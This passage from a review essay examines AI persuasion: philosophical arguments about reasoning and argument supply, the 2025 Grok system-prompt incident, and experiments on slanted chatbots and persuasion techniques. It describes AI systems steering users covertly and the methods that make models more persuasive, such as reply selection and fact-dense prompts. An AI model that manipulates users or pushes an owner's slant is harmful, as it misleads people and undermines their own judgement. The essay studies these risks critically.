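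For that to happen, though, the model must know the truth, Maya must have some reason to believe that it is reliable, and the people who run it must not be able to order arguments for whichever side they like. At present they can. McKenna observes that a chatbot will argue that eating meat is wrong and then, if asked, that there is nothing wrong with it. It might answer direct questions accurately, but from an argument someone has ordered, we mainly learn what that person wanted to prove. If false conclusions are harder to argue for in practice, the likelihood ratio will stay above 1 even for ordered arguments.

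Maya can use the same flexibility to protect herself, by asking the chatbot for the best case against road tolls. If she finds that equally convincing, she learns that the first case was very weak evidence for tolls. Deller fears that AI will instead intensify motivated reasoning, in which people seek support for what they already want to believe. A driver who hates tolls can now easily find a clever argument against them.

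### Opinions without the understanding behind them

John Stuart Mill thought that people needed to hear the other side even when they were right. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," he wrote in *On Liberty*, in a passage that McKenna quotes. Mill thought that people who can't answer the opposing reasons, or don't even know what they are, should suspend judgement, because otherwise they are following authority or inclination. He called opinions that people repeat but can't explain "dead dogmas".

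As McKenna admits, this is a very demanding standard for an individual. Most people believe that the Earth goes round the Sun but couldn't answer a clever opponent who denied it. That does little harm as long as other people can. The Millian Argument is therefore about society as a whole. If people let AI construct and assess their arguments, eventually nobody may understand some important subjects, and people may lose the ability to think critically about them.

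Books and computers didn't have this effect, because someone still had to read the material to summarise it. If a ministry receives 5,000 responses to a plan for higher water charges, an official who spends a month summarising them can afterwards tell the minister why farmers object and which objections are weak. If a language model summarises them in two minutes instead, the minister may receive the same bullet points, but nobody in the ministry will have read the responses.

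McKenna is "in two minds" about the argument, mainly because it is unclear how convenient summaries would lead to general ignorance. A machine's ability to produce arguments doesn't explain why people would stop producing their own, or stop questioning the machine's output. Without such an explanation, McKenna finds the argument rather alarmist. But McKenna has no doubt that the change is very large, and points out that nobody living when writing was new could have predicted its effects.

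A comment on Daily Nous suggests one way it could happen. The commenter had given half-written papers to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and sometimes found its reasoning hard to follow. With human authors, the commenter had always assumed that a difficult passage made sense and would be worth the effort, but couldn't assume this with Claude. Another reader reported the same experience. If many people react this way, they may reasonably give up on difficult texts, and the doubt Deller describes would lead to the ignorance Mill feared.

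### Whether relying on AI weakens reasoning

Several experiments published in 2026 provide firmer evidence about how people might stop thinking for themselves. Shaw and Nave studied what they call cognitive surrender, adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny and letting it replace one's own judgement. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tend to have an obvious but wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers varied. Accurate advice improved people's results, but faulty advice made them less accurate than people who had no AI. Consulting the assistant also raised participants' confidence, even when it led them to wrong answers.

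This weakens McKenna's first reply to the Rationality Argument. The person with the tax chatbot was rational because they thought about its arguments, whereas people who surrender in Shaw and Nave's sense hardly think about the AI's arguments. Mill's advice to suspend judgement is weakened too, because AI advice makes people less willing to do so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate.

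Other studies suggest that AI help can also leave people less capable after they stop using it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) randomly assigned 354 people to solve 15 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, which would supply a solution if they typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems. People who had used the assistant did worse on these and skipped more of them, which the researchers treated as a sign of giving up because wrong answers carried no penalty. However, the test came immediately after the help ended, so some of the effect may be annoyance at losing the assistant rather than a lasting loss of ability.

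Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested people on logic puzzles before, during and after a period when AI help was available. When help cost less, people asked for it more often. Those who asked for it did worse once it was gone, while people who put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more. Weaker solvers may ask for help more, which would explain part of the difference, although the statistical model estimates each person's initial ability separately. People's scores with AI also overstated how well they would do without it, so a decline in ability might go unnoticed while AI was available.

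*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained from them. People raised similar fears about calculators, but the paper argues that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines saved time without reducing how much people retained. A student who uses a calculator still decides what to calculate, while a student with a chatbot can hand over the whole problem. The effect of AI varied with students' age and with supervision, which suggests that it depends on how people use AI.

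None of this directly tests the Millian Argument. The two experiments used fractions and logic puzzles, which have correct answers, unlike most political questions, and they measured what happened soon after people used AI, not over years. Avoiding the harm Mill worried about also doesn't require everybody to keep reasoning well, since a society can manage if enough specialists do. But the next generation of specialists must first learn their subjects as students, so the findings about learning are more troubling than those about adults who accept bad advice.

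### How much control people have over their beliefs

Even someone who reasons well may find it hard to abandon a belief. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, is concerned with the control that people have over forming and revising their beliefs. The main example is a woman who was brought up to believe that white people are superior. She learns that there is no scientific evidence for this and wants to stop believing it. AI could make that harder in three ways:

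1. Propagandists can use it to find her and send her racist material.
2. Search engines and social media can surround her with people who share the belief, so that she rarely hears from anyone else.
3. AI can make statistics so readily available that she relies on them instead of looking for causes. She might learn that skin colour is correlated with success in her society and take this as support for what she was taught.

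Only the first requires anyone to intend the result. Coeckelbergh claims only that AI makes it easier for the woman to keep her belief than to change her mind, not that it takes away her freedom to change it. People may fall into a kind of "epistemic laziness", accepting whatever information is easiest to get without asking how it fits together.

Coeckelbergh usefully describes how people can lose control without anyone deceiving them, but doesn't measure how often it happens, and most of the examples are about social media and search engines. Chatbots may work differently. *Playing with the dials of belief*, which also discusses delusions associated with AI, suggests that chatbots can support longer and more reflective questioning, which at least appears to strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves. The woman could ask a chatbot whether the correlation proves what she was taught,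 and a good one would explain why it doesn't.

The experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that conversations with AI can change long-held beliefs. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* attributes this to the AI "taking on the cognitive labor of debunking", since few people could assemble so many relevant facts themselves. That makes a false belief easier to give up, but the AI has done the work that Mill wanted people to do. People persuaded this way may have no answer the next time a believer challenges them. The lasting effect in the experiment Linch cites shows that people kept the conclusion, but not that they remembered the reasons for it.

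## The view that the danger is who controls the supply of arguments

If people increasingly take their arguments from AI, it matters who decides which arguments the AI supplies. McKenna considers this the main reason to worry about AI persuasion and calls the case for it the Sophistry Argument. The argument doesn't require AI to persuade better than people do. It starts from what is missing when a chatbot argues and ends with the power of the few companies that can build the best chatbots.

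### An arguer for hire

Someone who tries to change another person's mind normally has something at stake, because they either believe what they are saying or have to keep up the pretence that they do. McKenna assumes that AI systems have no beliefs or other mental states. If so, a chatbot is neither committed to its claims nor pretending to be.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a similar detachment in people, which he called bullshit. Unlike a liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter doesn't care whether a claim is true as long as it serves his purpose. A chatbot is indifferent in a more literal sense, because it has no attitude to the truth at all. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* gives the comparison some support, since the models that debated so well could not show that they understood the dialogue's deeper structure.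 But the comparison can mislead, because a bullshitter gets no training in accuracy, while developers can train a model to be accurate even if it has no attitude to accuracy.

McKenna prefers a comparison with the sophists of ancient Greece, who taught argument and rhetoric for money. In the modern and perhaps unfair sense of the word, a sophist is an "arguer for hire", who will argue for any conclusion without endorsing it and then argue the opposite for the next client. *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (2024) defines sophistry more narrowly, as persuasive but logically invalid reasoning. McKenna's sense also covers good arguments, so correcting a chatbot's logic would not answer the objection.

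*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with 6,157 people in which researchers had models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI argue for a policy with participants who opposed it and against the same policy with participants who supported it.

Having no stake isn't obviously a fault. McKenna points out that people often lie because they have something to gain, as a salesman on commission does. A chatbot gains nothing from a sale, but its owner might. Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income for their experiment partly because AI developers are closely associated with the idea. OpenResearch, a non-profit chaired by Sam Altman, has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI. Velez and colleagues thought AI companies were more likely to steer users on a subject like this than on abortion, where the companies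 have no evident stake.

A better reason to regret losing the human stake is that it limits what people will agree to argue for. Suppose a developer wants a town to close its only library and needs people to write letters and knock on doors. Some will refuse because they like the library or because their neighbours would remember. The developer's trouble finding help is a rough sign of how little support the idea has. A chatbot refuses only what its training or instructions lead it to refuse, so a cause with money but no supporters can produce as many arguments as a popular one. Public relations firms already sell a similar service, but they charge by the hour.

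### The marketplace of arguments

On most disputed questions there are good arguments for incompatible conclusions. Nobody can think of them all on their own, so people rely on friends, newspapers, think tanks and universities to supply them. McKenna hopes that this marketplace of arguments will offer a representative sample, with the central arguments on every side and a proportionate number of weaker ones. A debate about whether morality is objective, for example, would go badly if people could find arguments for only one answer.

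McKenna's case that AI threatens this marketplace runs as follows:

1. People can think responsibly about a disputed question only if they can find the main arguments on each side.
2. Producing and spreading arguments used to take time and work, which limited how much any one supplier could contribute.
3. AI can produce huge numbers of arguments within minutes, and the quantity often more than makes up for any loss of quality.
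4. Only a few companies have the money, skills and infrastructure to build and run the leading models.
5. Those few companies can therefore dominate the marketplace and determine the balance of arguments that people encounter.

Nobody has to intend harm. A company's managers might sincerely believe that nuclear power is the best way to cut emissions, and train its assistant to explain the case for it fully but mention only the best-known objection. Everything the assistant told people would be true. But fewer people would hear the less familiar objections, such as who pays when construction runs late, and if the managers were wrong, fewer people would be able to notice. The company would be doing to a whole society what Anna did to Bob when she left out facts about the fetus.

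Much of the sceptics' evidence does not count against this worry. A low limit on how far people can be persuaded would rule out hypersuasion, but an assistant that rarely changes anyone's mind in one conversation could still determine which considerations people ever hear. The worry depends on arguments having some influence in the long run, because otherwise it would not matter who supplied them.

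This view also seems to assume that there is a correct balance of arguments, which companies could distort, but people disagree about what that balance is. McKenna admits that someone who thinks morality is objective will probably think the balance of arguments favours objectivity, while an opponent will think the reverse. The obvious rules for setting the balance don't resolve the disagreement. Equal space for every side would give the claim that the Earth is flat as much room as the claim that it is round. Allocating space by strength requires someone to judge how strong each argument is, and allocating it by popularity favours whatever most people already believe. McKenna expects the same disagreements to arise over any rules for persuasive AI.

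*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compared slanted chatbots with a neutral one, which declined to take a position on 76% of the items in a test of political leanings. Yet the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on little-known subjects that liberals usually support, such as a century-old conservation law called the Lacey Act. Perhaps the chatbot had a hidden slant, or perhaps people who learn about a conservation law tend to like it. Nobody could tell which without a view about what well-informed people ought to think.

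### Whether a chatbot can be a partner in discussion

One way around this problem is to ask who can change the balance of arguments and whether they are accountable to anyone, rather than what the right balance is. In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) reaches this question through the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

According to Habermas, people who talk in order to understand each other claim that what they say is true, that it is right by shared norms, and that they mean it. Others can challenge any of these claims. Norms are valid only if everyone affected could approve them in such a discussion. Monti argues that a chatbot can't really make any of these claims. It has no experience of the world to check facts against, it doesn't relate as an equal to the people it talks to, and it has no inner states to express sincerely.

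A chatbot also can't revise the rules it follows. If its developers ban a word, Monti argues, it can neither use the word nor contest the ban. It may produce a criticism of the ban when asked, but the ban stays in place. Users can't convince the chatbot, even though what it says can change their minds. Monti calls such systems "linguistic machines" because they perform like speakers without being partners in the conversation. If chatbots could explain their answers, for instance by showing which training sources mattered most, users would at least be treated as people who are owed reasons, but the exchange would still be one-sided.

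Neither a chatbot nor an encyclopedia is a partner in discussion, and nobody minds that about an encyclopedia. A chatbot is more worrying because it answers its users' objections, and because its developers can change its perspective while millions of people are using it, without giving them any part in the decision. An encyclopedia's publisher can't rewrite the copies on its readers' shelves.

Monti is also concerned with vocabulary. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Monti thinks people work out what they value using shared words, such as "noble" and "vile", whose meanings develop as people talk to one another. An assistant that always calls an inheritance "family savings", or always calls it "unearned wealth", influences a discussion of inheritance tax before anyone offers an argument. If chatbots fill public discussion with particular terms, other views may become harder to express.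 Monti calls this "linguistic value capture", adapting C. Thi Nguyen's idea that an institution's ready-made statement of a value can take over people's own deliberation.

Monti considers this a form of domination, which the philosopher Philip Pettit defined as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in someone else's choices. A company can have this capacity without using it, so people can object to its unaccountable power over public argument even if it has used that power well so far, and even if nobody knows what a perfectly fair balance would be. This makes McKenna's conclusion easier to defend.

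Monti doesn't measure whether chatbots have changed anyone's vocabulary. The research Monti reviews suggests that models express values erratically, depending on the language and context. An erratic model would not push society in a consistent direction by accident, so the danger comes mainly from people who deliberately set its perspective. Monti notes that major political actors are competing to support models that reflect their worldviews.

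### Grok and South Africa

In May 2025 somebody very crudely set the perspective of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began to discuss a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes how a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, and Grok gave them and then went on to discuss attacks on white farmers. According to Space Daily, when a user asked why it was obsessed with the subject, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had previously accused the country's leaders of openly pushing for genocide of white people.

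xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot and that users normally do not see. It said the change, made at about 3:15 that morning, broke its internal policies. The company held an employee responsible, as Arab News (2025) reports. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, change how it reviews them and set up a team to monitor the chatbot around the clock. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, as The Decoder (2025) points out.

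The episode is better evidence about control than about persuasion. It lasted a few hours and provoked a backlash, and nobody measured whether it convinced anyone. But one edit to a set of instructions changed what a chatbot told people across a large social network. If xAI's account is right, an employee could make such an edit without the company's approval, so the people able to bias the supply of arguments may not be limited to the heads of a few companies.

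Users noticed because Grok's claims had nothing to do with their questions. A chatbot that steers people this clumsily also risks losing users. They would have found it much harder to detect an instruction to favour one side only when someone asked about South Africa. Publishing the system prompt would expose such an instruction, but not a slant from the model's training.

### Experiments with subtler slants

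Several experiments have tested slants that users are less likely to notice. An early one, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant configured to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. The assistant's slant affected the opinions in their posts, as assessed by 500 independent judges, and their answers in a survey afterwards.

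*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* extended this to subjects such as the death penalty in two experiments with 2,582 people. When one participant typed "In my view", the assistant suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who used the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

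The assistant influenced people more than the same suggestions did when people just read them as text. This fits the idea that people persuade themselves by writing an argument in their own words. But that can't be the whole explanation, because even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the assistant's view. Warnings didn't help. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," Mor Naaman of Cornell University, who worked on both writing studies, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

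Naaman argues that a biased model could change an election's outcome, since "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". This goes beyond the evidence, because the experiments measured opinions on particular issues after a writing task, and voters' choice of party is much harder to change.

For the supply of arguments, though, AI's effect on what people write may matter more than its effect on what they think. Hundreds of millions of people now draft and refine text with AI, including in politics and law, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). If the tool has a slant, its arguments can reach readers who never use AI, under the name of someone they trust.

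Fisher and colleagues tested decisions as well as opinions. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and randomly gave each a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them about the slant. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They proposed a division, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final choice. The clearest changes, in percentage points of the budget, were these:

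| Participants | Chatbot | Average change after the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Conservative | Education −5.7, veterans +5.5 |
| Republicans | Liberal | Public safety −6.6, education +5.0 |

Each group moved towards the views of a chatbot that leaned against its own party. People who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't, while people who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less. These comparisons are less reliable because the study didn't randomly assign people to notice bias or to know about AI. The division was also imaginary, so the mayors lost nothing by taking the chatbot's advice. In the other task, on unfamiliar political topics, people mostly used the chatbot like a search engine, and about 81% began by asking what the topic was. This is more worrying than an argument would be, because people looking up a definition have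 little reason to expect persuasion.

Velez and colleagues also tested how long such influence lasts. In the early weeks of their study, before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it positively or gave a balanced account of its pros and cons. Among 2,922 people, the positive version made opinions of social media more favourable than the balanced version did, by 0.168 standard deviations, and the difference was still 0.101 three weeks later. The effect is small, but it comes from the slant alone, because both groups discussed the same subject with the same kind of assistant.

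These experiments show that a company could influence users who ask about a subject on which its product is biased but, like survey experiments generally, they don't measure how often people ask about such subjects.

### Making arguments and reaching people

McKenna's fourth step, that only a few companies can build the leading models, is weaker than it looks. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the leading ones. The Sophistry Argument requires only that AI be about as persuasive as people, and models reached that level years ago. A campaign, a religious movement or a foreign government can therefore already produce arguments in enormous quantities without the leading companies' permission.

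*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) gives reasons to expect both more and less concentrated control of persuasive AI. It found that post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product, could add more persuasive power than greater size. The largest gain, between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, was 3.5 percentage points, compared with an estimated 1.6 from making a model ten times larger. Powerful organisations could gain more power through privileged access to the best techniques. However, the paper warns that unscrupulous groups could build their own highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on the largest commercial models.

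Anyone who wants to persuade people with AI needs an audience as well as arguments. Velez and colleagues, a team of three political scientists, built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and a phone app, running partly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and instructed it to argue for or against a policy. But they had to recruit users by email and pay them to keep talking to it, whereas a company whose assistant people already consult every day doesn't have to do either.

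The position of a message also matters, and only the company that runs a search engine can put a summary at the top of its results. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results, some with an AI-written summary that favoured one side of a public debate. People who saw a summary shifted their attitudes, intentions and policy support towards the side it favoured. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, but position made no difference to intentions or policy support.

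The concentration argument is therefore stronger when it is about distribution. McKenna's own comparison, to the technology companies that already control much of what people see online, is also about distribution. Open-weight models let more people make arguments, but they don't give those people an audience. Users can limit a company's power by switching to another assistant, but only if they notice the slant, and most people in the writing experiments did not.

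### Whether rival persuaders cancel out

If both sides of a debate have persuasive AI, their efforts might cancel out. Whether they do depends on what each side can afford. Suppose a city of a million voters is deciding whether to expand its airport, and each conversation with a campaign's chatbot moves a voter 2 points towards that campaign on a 100-point scale. The airport's owners pay for 300,000 conversations and local residents pay for 100,000. If the effects simply add up, average opinion moves towards expansion by:

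(300,000 − 100,000) × 2 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.4 points

Equal budgets would have produced no shift. With unequal budgets, if both chatbots become twice as persuasive, the shift doubles to 0.8 points, so the richer side benefits even though both sides have the same improvement. Lowering the cost of persuasion can reduce the advantage of money. If conversations become so cheap that both sides can talk to every voter, the shift returns to zero.

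In practice, voters have to be willing to talk, so both campaigns will need a service that voters already use. The company that runs it could then decide the outcome by giving one side better access or a better model. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests now decided by human motivation, reasoning and skill could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI.

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study how cheap persuasion would change the incentives of political leaders ("elites"). A leader needs a majority to enact a policy and can pay to change public opinion. Larger shifts cost disproportionately more. The leader may want a different policy in future. Polarisation here means how evenly opinion is split, not how much people dislike each other.

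Suppose a government has 70% support for its current policy and an even chance of wanting the opposite policy next year. Moving opinion by 10 points costs £1 million, and moving it by 20 points costs £4 million. The policy is worth £9 million to the government each year, and the government needs only a tie to get its way.

- **If it waits**, it faces a 50% chance of having to move opinion by 20 points, at an expected cost of £2 million.
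- **If it reduces support to 60% now**, it pays £1 million, plus a 50% chance of paying another £1 million later. The expected total is £1.5 million.

The government saves money by weakening support for a policy it currently favours. Kunievsky proves that this holds generally for a single leader. If p is the share of people who support a policy and p′ is the share after the leader intervenes, then:

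|p′ − ½| ≤ |p − ½|

The leader either leaves public opinion alone or moves it closer to an even split, because a divided public is cheap to redirect. As persuasion becomes cheaper, the leader makes that move faster.

The calculation changes if two leaders alternate in power and always want opposite policies. An evenly split public is then a risk, because the next leader can shift it just as cheaply. At the prices above, a shift of 30 points costs £9 million, which is all the policy is worth, so a policy with 80% support is safe from the rival. A leader about to lose power may therefore pay to build that much support. Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock".

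Cheaper persuasion makes the leader's position less secure. If the price falls by half, the leader needs about 92% support to be safe. If it falls to a quarter of its original level, the rival can afford a shift of 60 points, so even unanimous support is not enough. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, when persuasion is cheap enough that neither leader can deter the other, both push the public towards an even split.

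The model assumes that leaders can buy any change in opinion they can afford, which the record of election campaigns contradicts. It also assumes that leaders take turns, so it doesn't cover two campaigns addressing the same voters at the same time, and it leaves out the companies that supply the AI. It is best read as an account of what leaders would want to do if persuasion became cheap and effective. In that case, competition doesn't necessarily restore the opinions people would have formed on their own, because rivals may manufacture a consensus or keep the public divided.

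## How persuasive AI is in experiments, and why

Leaders can use AI to shift public opinion, as they do in Kunievsky's model, only if talking to AI changes people's minds. In 2023 and 2024, AI was roughly as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies of models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, with 17,422 participants. On average, AI beat human persuaders by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The results varied widely, and in one of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than people with a cash incentive to succeed. AI seemed to do better in conversations than in single messages, but Hölbling and colleagues had only 12 comparisons and warn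 that their statistical model may fit them too closely.

The largest experiments since then come from overlapping teams at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), AISI's review of two years of its own work, covers dozens of studies and over 80,000 participants. It concludes that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations, but it isn't independent confirmation of AISI's findings.

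### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges for the same fee. Averaged across versions of the experiment, AI moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group.

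The researchers varied the models and their instructions to see what increased the effect:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
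| Choosing the most promising of several replies (leading companies' models) | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

GPT-4.5 was more persuasive in conversation, but a single message had about two-thirds of the effect. Conversations, in which people could argue back, moved opinion by about 10.5 points, and a single message moved it by about 7.

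AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* reports that two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart, differed in persuasiveness by more than the researchers would expect even from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI has not explained what it changed, so nobody outside the company knows whether it was trying to make the model more persuasive. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive.

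The researchers also tried to train models for persuasion themselves. One method was to have a model imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations, which made no clear difference. The other resembled Burtell and Woodside's example of a politician choosing between speeches:

1. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a given reply would change someone's opinion.
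2. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies.
3. The predictor scored the drafts, and the participant saw the one with the highest score.

This method raised the effect of a small open-weight model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method added much less to the leading companies' models, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that the predictor had little to choose from.

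Instructions made a similar difference. The researchers compared eight prompts, and the one telling the model to provide facts and evidence was 27% more effective than the one that simply told it to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques with a good reputation among political scientists did worse than that simple prompt: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

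### Why personal information added so little

Floridi's account of hypersuasion depends heavily on personalisation, and an early experiment seemed to support the account. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate either a human or GPT-4, and gave some debaters personal details about their opponents. GPT-4 had a clear advantage over humans only when it had these details. This was the only experiment with personalised persuasion that Hölbling and colleagues found for their meta-analysis.

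In the 2025 experiments, personalisation added 0.43 points on average and always less than 1 point. The researchers tried three methods: giving models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, training models on personalised conversations, and training the predictor to take account of details such as age, gender and party.

The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Salvi's team compared AI with people, while the later researchers compared AI that had personal information with AI that didn't. The early experiment was also small, with about 300 people in each comparison that the meta-analysis uses. Suppose a study has 150 people in each of two groups, and their opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points. The margin of error for the difference between the groups is then:

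1.96 × 25 × √(2 ÷ 150) ≈ 5.7 points

A study of that size would almost certainly fail to detect an effect of 0.43 points, because an estimate would have to be about 13 times as large to be statistically significant. The bigger study therefore gives a better estimate of how much a few personal details add.

A chatbot without personal details about a participant can still tailor its replies to what they say, so comparing it with one that has those details measures only what the details add, not the full effect of tailoring. A few survey answers are also a poor substitute for the months of conversations an assistant may have stored from a regular user, and no one has tested how much more persuasive those would make it.

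### AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI beats the best human persuaders, in a paper that first appeared as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Three of the experiments concerned ten British policy proposals, such as raising the state pension age or returning the Parthenon Marbles. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to concentrate on information. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

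The results, in points on the 100-point scale, were these:

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with AI in the second experiment only, where AI did slightly better than its overall average.

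**The first experiment** pitted AI against random online workers, talented amateurs and debaters. The researchers found the amateurs by holding a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and inviting roughly the best tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue for, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The random workers had no time to prepare, so the differences between the human groups reflect preparation and pay as well as skill.

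Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, to check whether the average hid a few exceptional ones. The best, a coached debater, moved opinion by about 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. Persuaders within the same group differed very little. AI's lead was larger with participants who initially disagreed with the proposal, and somewhat larger with those who knew less about it.

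In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after studying the AI that had beaten them. Over two four-hour sessions, they could talk to it, read its instructions, see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and check what the AI would have written at any point in an old conversation. The debaters then wrote longer messages with about 54% more factual claims, but were only about 1 point more persuasive than before, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

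The third experiment tested 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, most of whom had had thousands of conversations. They did no better than the tournament's top amateurs. Perhaps much of what canvassers learn, such as how to use a pause or a smile, is of little use in a chat window.

The main limit on this result is that participants and persuaders were strangers who could only type to each other. To keep out AI-generated text, Hackenburg and colleagues prevented copying and pasting and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. They acknowledge that this may have slowed people down compared with settings where they can paste in prepared answers, and that AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

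### More facts in less time

AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can deliver. In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation in the second experiment by holding some of the AI persuaders to human speed and length, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per message. These persuaders did 4.2 points worse than unrestricted AI and no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

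The restriction reduced the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings changed as one would expect if facts were what mattered. Their ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much, and they found the restricted AI more humanlike. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, those who made more claims also changed opinions more. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, AI no longer had a clear advantage.

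The same pattern appeared in the 2025 experiments. When instructed to use facts, the newer version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion.

This explanation is convincing but incomplete. The restriction made AI both slower and briefer, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Longer messages also contain more facts, so the effects of length and facts are hard to separate. And facts can't fully explain the results. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims, but that was only 1.6 more per conversation, an increase from about three to four or five. The restricted AI made about 12 and persuaded no better, so each fact seems to have been more persuasive when the debaters used it.

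### Good argument or too much to check

If AI persuades by giving people relevant facts, this looks a lot like rational persuasion as Mitchell and Douglas define it. Evidence worked better than stories and appeals to values, and participants thought they had learned something, which also counts in AI's favour.

But 37 claims in about 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check them while also reading the rest of each message and writing replies. Participants may have understood the claims, but they mostly had to take them on trust from a source they could not identify. The claims were also one-sided by design, and some were false, more often in the most persuasive versions.

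A large number of facts could also persuade people who hardly consider them. Hölbling and colleagues describe the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a standard theory in psychology on which people either weigh a message's arguments or rely on cues such as the source's apparent credibility. They suggest that AI is most persuasive when people weigh the arguments. However, a long list of figures can itself be a cue, because it makes the writer look like an expert. Someone impressed in this way would probably also report that the arguments were strong and that they had learned a lot, so the participants' ratings don't show whether people weighed the arguments or relied on cues.

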